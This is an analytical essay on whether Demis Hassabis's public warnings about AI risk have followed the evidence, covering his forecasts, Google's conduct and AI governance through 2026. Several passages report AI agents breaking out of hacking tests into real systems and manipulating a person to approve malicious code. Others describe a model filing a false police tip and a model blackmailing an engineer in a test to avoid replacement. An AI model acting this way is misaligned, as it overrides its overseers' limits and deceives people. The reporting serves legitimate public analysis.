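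By then he had found a more willing government at home. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that humanity might be nearing the point where AI systems could improve themselves with little or no human instruction. Burnham wanted developers to disclose the risks they find, independent experts to be able to test the most powerful models, and people to be able to step in when a system goes wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, said current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

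Burnham asked the institute to develop new international standards with industry and said he would chair a cabinet committee on AI. He also wants an agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Such an agreement would be closer than a body set up in Washington to the worldwide cooperation Hassabis used to insist on, although the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements.

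Hassabis shared Burnham's statement on X. According to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), he wrote that human oversight and safety standards that change with the technology were essential to managing the risks and fulfilling AI's potential. He said he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance. He did not say, in that post or in his July essay, whether he would accept a British test as a condition of releasing Gemini in Britain.

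## Whether the warnings have followed the evidence

In 2015 Hassabis told reporters that any AI worth worrying about was decades away. In November 2026 he was publicly supporting a prime minister who warned that AI might soon improve itself without people. The evidence changed over those years, so one would expect such a shift from someone whose confidence matches the evidence. But Google also won and lost its lead in AI during that time, and Hassabis changed jobs. It counts in favour of his calibration if his warnings grew stronger soon after new findings, whatever Google's position, and against it if they did so mainly when Google was losing.

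| Date | What he said | Evidence at the time | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The danger is decades away | A program that had learned to play Atari games | Had bought DeepMind the year before |
| January 2023 | AI is close to being able to do civilisation deep damage | Fluent but unreliable chatbots | Alarmed by ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | Current systems pose no risk, but the next few generations may | GPT-4, which could write code but not work alone for long | Racing to finish Gemini |
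| June 2025 | Existential risk is reportedly "still theoretical" | Models that deceived people in staged tests | Catching up with OpenAI |
| December 2025 | AI-aided attacks on energy or water systems are close to happening already | Hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations | Ahead, after Gemini 3 |
| February 2026 | Research into the threats is urgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks | At or near the front |
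| May 2026 | Progress is outpacing understanding | Anthropic's Mythos model | Presenting products at its developer conference |
| July 2026 | The world needs "urgent action" | Mythos, and the first reports of agents hacking outside systems | Flagship overdue, well-known researchers leaving |
| October 2026 | The hacks are "early warning shots" | More incidents with agents | Recovering with Gemini 4; Hassabis now chair |
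| November 2026 | Self-improvement without human review could outrun control | AI doing part of the work of building its successors | Four Gemini 4 models in five weeks |

### From "decades" to "the next few generations"

In late 2014 Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Hassabis replied the following February, when DeepMind published a paper on its Atari-playing program in *Nature*. He agreed there were risks to bear in mind but said the worrying technology was decades away. In 2016 he suggested to the Guardian that a long private meeting had eased Hawking's fears.

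The public evidence supported Hassabis, since the program had mastered some simple games and could do nothing else. But DeepMind's founders had planned the company in 2010 as a roughly 20-year project, which left 15 years rather than "decades", and Shane Legg had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. Hassabis could fairly say that a plan isn't a forecast, since a founder may aim for 2030 while expecting to miss. Even so, his answer to Musk was more reassuring than his company's own timetable.

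By January 2023, when Time published a profile of him, Demis Hassabis thought AI was close to producing tools that could badly damage civilisation, and he advised against moving fast and breaking things. Although the profile appeared after ChatGPT had embarrassed Google, he was probably speaking before anyone had overtaken him, because Time interviewed him in November 2022 and ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month.

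Nine months later, in October 2023, he sounded slightly calmer. GPT-4 had made AI more capable, yet he now placed the danger a few generations away. He had also taken charge of Gemini. The change in wording means little, because "close" and "the next few generations" may describe the same stretch of time. The remark is also the best forecast on his record. He named planning and memory as the abilities that would bring danger, and less than three years later agents that could plan were breaking into other organisations' computers.

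### Theoretical, then almost happening

If Hassabis did call existential risk "still theoretical" in June 2025, he was right about the world outside laboratories, but researchers had already caught models deceiving their testers in laboratory experiments. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that one of its models tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being replaced. The danger was much less theoretical than Hassabis's own prediction that same June, noted by Wilkins, that an era in which people would colonise the galaxy would start in 2030.

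At an Axios conference in December 2025, Hassabis said that AI-aided attacks on energy or water systems were close to happening already, though perhaps not with very sophisticated AI. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. No other warning of his follows a new finding so closely. Google had nothing obvious to gain from the warning, because Gemini 3 had just put the company ahead of its rivals.

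Hassabis's call for "urgent" research, which he made to the BBC in February 2026, is a weaker example of a warning that followed the evidence. Seven months earlier he had told Lex Fridman that the field needed about ten times as much work on the risks, so only the word "urgent" was new.

### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Since the same knowledge helps both programmers and criminals, Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of companies and other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had anything similar. Mythos was good evidence that AI could become dangerous in one field well before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

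At an advertising festival in Cannes in June, Hassabis told Semafor's Reed Albergotti that he doubted models like Mythos, which work on text and code, could lead to AGI on their own, because intelligence has to understand the physical world. AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) reports the conversation.

Hassabis was arguing at an awkward time that video models, in which Google had invested heavily, mattered more than code. A rival was ahead in code, and Google's shares had fallen nearly 7% that Monday after two researchers left for competitors: John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, and Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind modern chatbots.

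But Hassabis had the idea before the bad week. He said in May, in the interview behind Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, that AGI would have to understand the physical world, and his interest in how the brain simulates the world goes back to his 2007 research. He may well be right about AGI, but this has little bearing on the danger, because a model can break into a power company's computers without that understanding.

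In July Hassabis published his essay proposing a standards body and calling for action during a "precious window before AGI arrives", a phrase TechRadar used in the headline of *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. He had already spent months briefing officials, so the hacking incidents disclosed that month can't have prompted the proposal, though Mythos might have partly prompted it.

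### The agents that got out

Companies test AI agents' hacking skills in closed environments, and in 2026 several agents got out. 刘 (2026), in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号*, lists the main cases.

The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed in July, began in an internal hacking test, and the agent reached a limited amount of private data. Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations without permission. One model had invented an online identity and tried to manipulate a person into approving malicious code.

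On 10 October Anthropic reported that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, though a spam filter caught the tip. Anthropic had told Claude to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages and had prohibited some actions, but not submitting forms.

These cases look more like agents continuing a task beyond the limits of a test than like machines rebelling, and as 刘 points out, they do not show that AI can already mount uncontrollable attacks. The companies had asked most of these agents to hack, and misjudged only where the hacking would stop. That is still a serious mistake, because safety testing depends on the test staying contained. The most worrying detail is that Anthropic found its three July cases by searching old records, and apparently nobody had noticed them at the time.

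### "Early warning shots"

At an AI summit in Dublin four days after Anthropic disclosed the false tip, Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" (The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026)). He said the systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but bigger incidents could follow if security did not catch up (The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026)).

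This is a good inference from the evidence. The incidents did little harm because the agents were weak and, in the police case, because a filter happened to work. A stronger agent that got out in the same way could do more harm. The conclusion fails only if safeguards improve as fast as the agents do.

Reports differ on the time frame he gave for serious incidents. ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar “incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026), an AFP story, gives one or two years. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), which relays Reuters, gives next year or the next few years. The difference affects when his prediction can be judged, because the first period ends in October 2028 and the second could run into the 2030s. He also said only that such incidents could happen, and did not define "serious".

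Even so, his timeline has shortened a great deal. In 2015 he said "decades", which meant 2035 at the earliest, so a serious incident by 2028 would come at least seven years ahead of that timeline.

His forecast for AGI has moved in the same direction. According to 程, he used to say it was five to ten years away, cut this to three to five at the start of 2026, and told the Wall Street Journal two to three in October. If the first range dates from 2025, the midpoints of the three ranges fall around 2032, in 2030 and in 2029, so the predicted date itself has moved earlier.

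A well-calibrated forecaster who expects to move his date earlier should move it now. Somebody who keeps revising in one direction is therefore probably reacting too slowly, but two revisions are too few to tell, since both would point to an earlier date one time in four by chance. Some of the change in Hassabis's forecasts may also come from phrasing. At Davos in January, the same month he said "three to five years", he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, according to dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). He had told Fridman much the same the previous July.

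His policy positions are harder to reconcile with his sense of urgency. In Dublin he asked AI companies to adopt safety practices from biology and nuclear power. He also supported an international standards body that would certify systems in proportion to their risk and adapt quickly. Yet InternetUA reports that he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists asked for similar limits. According to 程's account of the Wall Street Journal interview, he also thought it completely wrong to regulate now what people do not yet fully understand, and believed that bad regulation does more harm than none.

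Perhaps he distinguishes a technical body from a law because the body can change its tests every few months, faster than a law can be amended. But if serious incidents may be a year away, somebody will have to write binding rules before scientists fully understand the systems, or there will be no binding rules in time.

### Self-improving AI

In November, Hassabis warned about AI that improves itself. He was speaking to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on the podcast Masters of Scale, and 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026) summarises the interview. AI systems can most easily improve themselves in mathematics, coding and games, because a computer can check the answers. Hassabis feared that if developers removed human review from this process, progress could become too fast to control and lead to an intelligence that people could not understand. He wanted laboratories to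 test one another's systems by attacking them, share what they learned, and for now build only tools that people can correct and switch off.

Hassabis had already said at Davos in January that it was unclear whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human, and that the loop carried risks (Gee, 2026). The evidence had since grown. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers, but that pieces of the loop were falling into place. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for Hassabis's institute, listed self-improvement among four routes from AGI to superintelligence.

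On 29 November, the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory. According to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026), he called self-improvement a significant reason for the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI systems now help his researchers design new models, produce training data and find mistakes. Kavukcuoglu said that people would continue to oversee the process.

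Kavukcuoglu's promise to keep humans in the loop does not strictly contradict Hassabis, who objects to a loop without human review. But oversight can be more or less thorough. Reviewers who have to approve four models in five weeks have less time for each, and a company can keep a person in the loop long after that person can no longer follow it.

Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research. Less than seven weeks later, its head of AI credited self-improvement for a faster schedule. The gain may have come between the two statements, he may have been boasting a little, or the statements may be based on different measures. Google ought to say which, because its framework treats substantial acceleration as a critical danger level.

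### Google's fortunes and his own

Google's place in the AI race explains Hassabis's warnings rather poorly. July 2026 gives some support to the suspicion that he warns people when Google is losing, since his company's flagship model was late, its researchers were leaving, and a new testing scheme would have applied first to the rivals who were ahead. But he also gave warnings in December 2025, when Google was ahead, and in October and November 2026, when it was releasing one strong model after another.

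His change of job is harder to rule out as an explanation. Since becoming chair in August, he has said when he expects serious incidents and backed a coordinated slowdown, and he might have found both harder to do as chief executive. But OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the hacks in July, within weeks of the change, so nobody can tell whether the new evidence or the new freedom made the difference. The incidents he cited in Dublin were also easy for him to mention, because the models known to be responsible came from Google's two main competitors. His response to a similar hack by a Gemini agent would be more revealing.

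Ten remarks can't show whether the warnings have followed the evidence. Hassabis has given hundreds of interviews, in which journalists chose the subjects and the quotations, and some of his remarks from late 2026 come through Spanish, Chinese or Ukrainian translations. The remarks also concern different dangers, and someone can consistently believe that hacking is an imminent danger and extinction a theoretical one. What he says in private may also differ.

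A more basic difficulty is that AI became more capable throughout these years, so anyone whose worry grew would appear to be following the evidence, even an executive who was only following public opinion. A better test would be whether he toned down his warnings during a period of reassuring evidence, but there has been no clear example of such a period.

### Most forecasters were too slow

A warning based on evidence can still come too late if people give it only after events that a good forecaster would have expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small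 margin. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd included his own failed predictions. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

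Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now, which is awkward for Hassabis, who is astounded that economists keep looking for AI in the GDP figures. Forecasts over a single year also held up better than Todd's headline suggests. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's misses are also related, since he blames them on two mistakes: he half expected the faster progress since 2024 to fade, and he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

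Hassabis does fairly well in the comparison. In January 2026 he named coding and mathematics as the areas where AI was advancing fastest, and expected the natural sciences to be harder. His estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 can't be judged yet. If his Dublin warning needs the same adjustment as other company leaders' predictions, "a year or two" becomes anything from one year to six. But Todd scored predictions about what AI can do and how much money it makes, and predictions of harm may go wrong in other ways.

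His results still challenge the assumption that a moderate forecast is a safe one. Between 2025 and 2026 the moderate forecast was usually too low, so a government that planned around it would have had less time than it expected. The clearest miss in Epoch AI's survey was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

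## Epistemic caution or reputational management

Someone whose forecasts turn out too moderate may have misread the evidence or had reasons to avoid controversy. Most of what Hassabis says fits both epistemic caution and reputational management, but the two explanations predict different results on five tests.

| Test | If the reason is caution | If the reason is reputation |
|---|---|---|
| The same standard for good and bad news | He is as careful about promising cures as about predicting disasters | He promises freely and warns sparingly |
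| Private words matching public ones | He says the same thing in both | He is more worried in private, or less |
| Statements that cost the company something | He makes them when the evidence calls for them | He avoids them, or makes them only when rivals pay too |
| Openness with unwelcome findings | The laboratory publishes them promptly | It publishes them late, softens them or holds them back |
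| Conduct that fits the words | The company keeps its promises when they become expensive | It drops them |

A few acts can be stronger evidence than hundreds of quotations, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose someone thinks scientific caution and reputation management are equally likely explanations for how Hassabis talks about risk. Nearly every AI executive says safety is important, so perhaps 95% of cautious scientists would say it and 90% of reputation managers. Hearing Hassabis say it raises the probability of caution from 50% to about 51%. But if 40% of cautious scientists would ask for a law that could delay their own product, and only 5% of reputation managers would, hearing him ask for one raises it from 50% to about 89%. He may well have both motives, in which case the probabilities are about which one he acts on when they conflict.

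Hassabis has never had full control over what Google publishes or which promises it keeps, so failures in these areas are weaker evidence about him than about Google.

### Promises and dangers in one interview

Hassabis does badly on the first test. He has given a date for the start of galactic colonisation, as Wilkins complained, but will not give odds of catastrophe. Perrigo (2025) asked him about both the best and the worst outcomes in one interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, so readers can easily compare the standards he applies to each.

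For the best case, Hassabis described a world ten or more years away in which AI had perhaps cured all diseases. Later he added nearly free energy, which would end water shortages by making desalination cheap, and eventually asteroid mining. Asked for the worst case, he said science fiction had covered it, and that misuse and loss of control worried him most. Perrigo pointed out that this wasn't a worst-case scenario and asked again. Hassabis answered that a system built to find cures could find toxins instead. In the published interview, which Time condensed, he never mentioned extinction, though he had signed a statement about it two years earlier.

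When Perrigo asked whether AI systems would seek power by default, Hassabis said "the risks are unknown", because very clever people disagreed about them. They also disagree about whether AI will cure all diseases, but he did not conclude from this that the benefits were unknown.

This unevenness is evidence against epistemic caution as the explanation, but it doesn't show that Hassabis was protecting Google. He may just be an enthusiast. He has wanted to build AGI all his life, and he told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that his optimism came from decades of living with AI: "I've thought about it; I've felt it." So much experience gives that feeling some weight, but it would lend about as much to a rough estimate of the danger, and he won't make one. Trusting one's instincts about benefits while demanding data about dangers is a bias, though people can have it sincerely.

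### What he told his biographer

Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is the best source on what Hassabis says offstage. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length and also talked to Hassabis's rivals, academic mentors, business partners and estranged co-founder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year*. Some of these people had reasons to contradict Hassabis. But Hassabis knew that Mallaby was writing a book, so even his interviews with Mallaby were not fully private.

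Hassabis described the size of the risk to Mallaby much as he does to everyone else. He suspected that it was "significant", the same word he used with Perrigo, so he was not saving a stronger word for private conversations.

He said he "thought long and hard" about signing the 2023 extinction statement and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because Yann LeCun and others were saying there was nothing to worry about, and he wanted credible people on record against them. Afterwards, he said, anyone who cited LeCun would hear that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis disagreed. So he signed partly to influence opinion, but he wanted people to take the danger more seriously, and one would expect an executive protecting a product to want the opposite.

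Other passages show Hassabis as more combative. *Book review*, a long post about the biography on the forum LessWrong, quotes what he told Mallaby about five months after ChatGPT appeared: "This is wartime". He complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. About a month later he signed the extinction statement. The two are more compatible than they seem, since he could believe the AI race was dangerous and still try to win it. But people who heard only the public warning would have underestimated how hard he meant to compete.

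Hassabis's worry about safety also predates his commercial interest in the subject. Mallaby told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that Hassabis and Shane Legg met at a lecture on safety, before they had a company to protect. According to the LessWrong post, Hassabis used to imagine gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre to build superintelligence safely. This resembles the "CERN for AGI" he now describes in interviews, so his private and public views match on this subject too.

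Mallaby is blunter than Hassabis. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), an interview from September, he called for urgent regulation and thought Europe would have to follow the United States' lead. A month later, in Dublin, Hassabis asked for a balance between regulation and opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). More than thirty hours with Hassabis evidently did not persuade Mallaby that regulation could wait. Mallaby also interviewed critics and can judge the evidence for himself, so his urgency does not show that he heard something frightening in confidence.

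### Statements that could cost Google something

In May 2023, Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement warning that AI might wipe out humanity. A chief executive who said this about his company's product would probably expect trouble from shareholders, but Hassabis took a smaller risk because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same statement. A customer frightened by it could hardly switch to either company for reassurance.

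Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a standards body would constrain Google more. If Congress or the administration adopted it in full, outsiders could eventually stop a new Gemini model from going on sale in the United States. Google's policy staff had asked for much less 19 days earlier, so Hassabis publicly went beyond his company's position while he was still its head of AI and its flagship model was already late. An executive who cared only about Google's standing could have simply endorsed the company's plan.

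There are reasons not to give Hassabis full credit. Every frontier laboratory would face the same tests, so Google wouldn't lose ground to its main rivals. He also told Axios that the "frontier" label would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", which makes it a doubtful example of a sacrifice.

A large company can also afford regulation more easily. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.02% of what Alphabet spent on capital projects in 2025, but a tenth of the budget of a start-up that spends $200 million a year. Hassabis would exempt developers below the frontier, so the start-up would pay nothing until its models became good enough to threaten Google's. This barrier is fairly mild, and it would matter more to companies that don't exist yet than to Google's strongest competitors, which are already rich enough to get over it.

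How much the standards body would burden Google also depends on what would happen without it. After the June 2026 freeze on its best models, Anthropic had to negotiate for two and a half weeks to release them. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. A test before release is more of a burden on Google than having no rules, but Google might prefer it to a government that could freeze Gemini without notice. A company that cared only about profit could therefore have wanted roughly what Hassabis asked for.

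A promise that bound only Google would be much better evidence. Hassabis could have said, for instance, that Google would not release Gemini models without an outside tester's approval, whatever its competitors did. The closest thing on record is Google's decision in September 2026 to temporarily withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, which gave up some business for safety, but Kavukcuoglu was running the laboratory by then.

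### Papers, resignations and a late model card

The clearest written evidence of reputational management at Google is from 2020. On 23 December, Reuters reported that the company had introduced an extra review for research on "sensitive topics" (carried by Business Recorder as *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, 2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as face analysis or bias in Google's own services. According to an internal page, seemingly harmless projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

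In at least three cases, reviewers asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. A draft of one paper, about the kind of software that recommends videos on YouTube, raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and increase political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The final version said that these systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and the authors removed every reference to Google's products.

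Another paper showed that language models could reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers cut a discussion of the legal risks, but Google let them publish the finding. Google was evidently more willing to publish an awkward technical result than a discussion of what it might mean for the company.

Google declined to comment to Reuters. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, had said that month that the company was working to improve its review of papers. He was responding to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru said Google had fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, told Reuters that blocking research on grounds unrelated to good peer review would be "a serious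 problem of censorship". Two months later, Google fired Mitchell, saying she had breached its code of conduct.

These cases are good evidence about Google but weak evidence about Hassabis. He did not run Google's in-house research in 2020, though he took over part of that organisation in the 2023 merger. The papers were also about present harms rather than catastrophe.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He said he left partly because of his age and partly to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", as he wrote on Twitter. He added that Google had acted very responsibly, and Dean replied that the company remained committed to a responsible approach. Hinton said nobody had ordered him to be quiet. He was rich enough not to need the job and as eminent as anyone in the field, yet he still felt that working for Google affected what he could say.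 Hassabis stayed, with far more responsibility for Google's products, and probably felt the constraint at least as much.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Hassabis's laboratory had made it harder for its scientists to publish (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers today (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)). Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI built its business on it.

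Much of this has an ordinary commercial explanation, and keeping powerful methods secret might even be safer than publishing them. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former researchers also said the laboratory had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. If that is right, the laboratory fell short of the scientific standard Hassabis recommends. The researchers said it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the policy did not always favour Google. Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that its new rules preserved researchers' ability to publish.

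The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro bears more directly on catastrophic risk. In 2024 Google and other companies promised at an international summit to report publicly on what their models could do and what risks they had found. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google published a six-page card three weeks later, which one governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome", and a longer report in late June.

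In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They complained that the card had no real detail about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether the British government's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders, including the institute, had tested the model.

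Part of the dispute was about when a model counts as deployed. Google called the March version a "preview" and promised a fuller report with the final release. The signatories wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. They were right, because a dangerous ability is no safer in a preview. Other companies behaved similarly. Meta published a thin model card for Llama 4, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. Their conduct makes Google's lapse less unusual but doesn't excuse it, and Hassabis was in charge when it happened.

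Google was more open in 2026, when it published a long safety report on Argon and some worrying test results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall record is mixed, and the worst evidence comes from earlier years.

### The weapons pledge

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. In 2018, after staff protested against a defence contract called Project Maven, Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed that passage in February 2025.

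Two months later, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he said. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. Open models almost as good as the best were now available to anyone for any purpose. He wanted DeepMind to concentrate on work such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he added, since a project's benefits still had to substantially outweigh its harms.

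The world had become more dangerous since 2014, and changing one's mind can be consistent with caution, but Google could have defended computer networks and detected pathogens without dropping its ban on weapons. Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed is also hard to accept, because the ban told everyone in advance what Google wouldn't do, and a promise to weigh benefits against harms lets the company decide each time.

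In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, which covers much more than cyber defence and biosecurity. Nolan reported that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They feared autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

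Alex Turner, who co-wrote the laboratory's main paper on AGI safety, resigned in June, citing the contract as the trigger. He had spent months arguing against it inside the company and tried to enlist Dean. In May, a group of London staff had started the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. A spokesperson said the process was at an early stage and that Google would negotiate in good faith.

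Several competitors, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, signed similar contracts. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered the armed forces to stop using its products. Google did not keep its own promise, and Anthropic's experience shows that keeping such a promise could be very expensive.

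Hassabis may still be sincere about the risk of extinction. Someone can fear AI and also want democracies to have the best AI, and the final decision on a Pentagon contract was presumably not his. But Google's record matters for his July proposal, which would begin with voluntary cooperation. The company's 2014 and 2018 commitments on weapons were also voluntary, and they lasted about ten and seven years, respectively.

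His own attempts at governance have mostly failed too. The Wire's review of the biography, *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don’t Know*, lists a series of failed experiments, from the outside panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work to the dream of a CERN for AI. These failures can be read in his favour, because he kept looking for ways to limit his own company's power. They also suggest he should by now be asking for something a parent company can't undo.

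### Why restraint pays

Epistemic caution and reputational management are hard to tell apart here because a reputation for restraint is valuable. A reviewer for The Critic wrote that Britain wants its boffins humble and that Hassabis "obligingly fits the bill", but also called him ferociously competitive. Hassabis said "the noises" he heard from the Trump administration about his July plan were "very positive". Officials would be less likely to respond that way to an executive known for exaggeration.

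Alphabet also benefits from Hassabis's measured tone. When Pichai and Hassabis announced the change of jobs in August 2026, Pichai mentioned how much time Hassabis had been spending on "engaging externally" and called the work of shaping AGI's future "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity". A Nobel laureate who speaks calmly about his worries for humanity is a considerable asset to a company that wants governments to trust it. Hassabis would say the same things whether he believed them or only wanted to be trusted.

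Alphabet's interests can affect what the public hears without changing what Hassabis says. The company can employ people with a range of sincere views and give the most prominent jobs to those whose views suit it. People who can't accept this tend to leave, as Hinton and Turner did. Those who remain may all be honest, and the company's public statements will still be about as moderate as its press office would want. Evidence that Hassabis is sincere therefore doesn't rule out this effect.

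### Critics from both sides

Some critics think Hassabis says far too little. They argue that people judge a danger by watching those who know it best. Hassabis has seen more of the frontier than almost anybody, so when he sounds calm, a minister may conclude that there is time, even though Hassabis has said there isn't enough. He has also asked for less than other worried experts. His July essay mentioned a slowdown as a possibility, while "Plan A", a proposal by a group of influential researchers (mentioned in Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*), included international collaboration and a coordinated delay.

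Hassabis's defenders can answer that officials listen to him because he doesn't exaggerate, and that one false alarm would end his influence. This may be true, but it means he chooses his words to protect his standing, which is reputational management even if he does it for the sake of safety. The approach also works only if he is willing to use his influence at some point. He should therefore have some idea of what an emergency would look like, but he has not said publicly what evidence would make him call for an immediate halt.

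Other critics think any talk of extinction serves the industry. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. LeCun, then at Meta, accused Hassabis, Altman and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun said.

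The case is stronger than it may sound. Talk of extinction can make AI look powerful and also give AI companies a say in the rules. If the danger is exotic enough, only they can claim to understand it, so governments will ask for their help. Hassabis did propose that the laboratories help design the first tests. A company can also warn about a future danger without changing much today. In 2023, for example, Google could warn about superintelligence without changing anything about YouTube.

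This explains why companies might tolerate such talk, but not where it came from. Hassabis and Legg were worried before they had anything to sell. Academics with no AI company to promote signed the 2023 statement, and Hinton quit his job at Google to say more. If fear of extinction were good for Google's business, one would also expect Google's lobbying to be full of it. Instead, the company's June 2026 policy paper called missing out on AI's benefits the greatest risk. LeCun had his own interest, since Meta was giving its models away and had the most to lose from rules against open models.

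One group of critics accuses Hassabis of serving Google by sounding calm about AI risk, and the other accuses him of serving it by sounding alarmed. If anything he might say counts as proof of self-interest, then self-interest doesn't explain why he says it. The two accusations can be reconciled, though, because the most profitable message for a large AI company is probably that AI is dangerous enough for governments to need the company's help, but not so dangerous that they should stop it. Hassabis says something close to that. It is also a reasonable view given the evidence, so he could have reached it without thinking about profits.

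### Sincerity, incentives and truth

People who discuss Hassabis's motives often argue about three questions at once: whether he believes what he says, whether his employer gains from it, and whether it is true. Answering one does not settle the others. Exxon's scientists seem to have believed their own accurate forecasts of global warming, while the company had reason to cast doubt on them and did so in public. Anyone who dismissed the forecasts because they came from an oil company would have been wrong about the climate.

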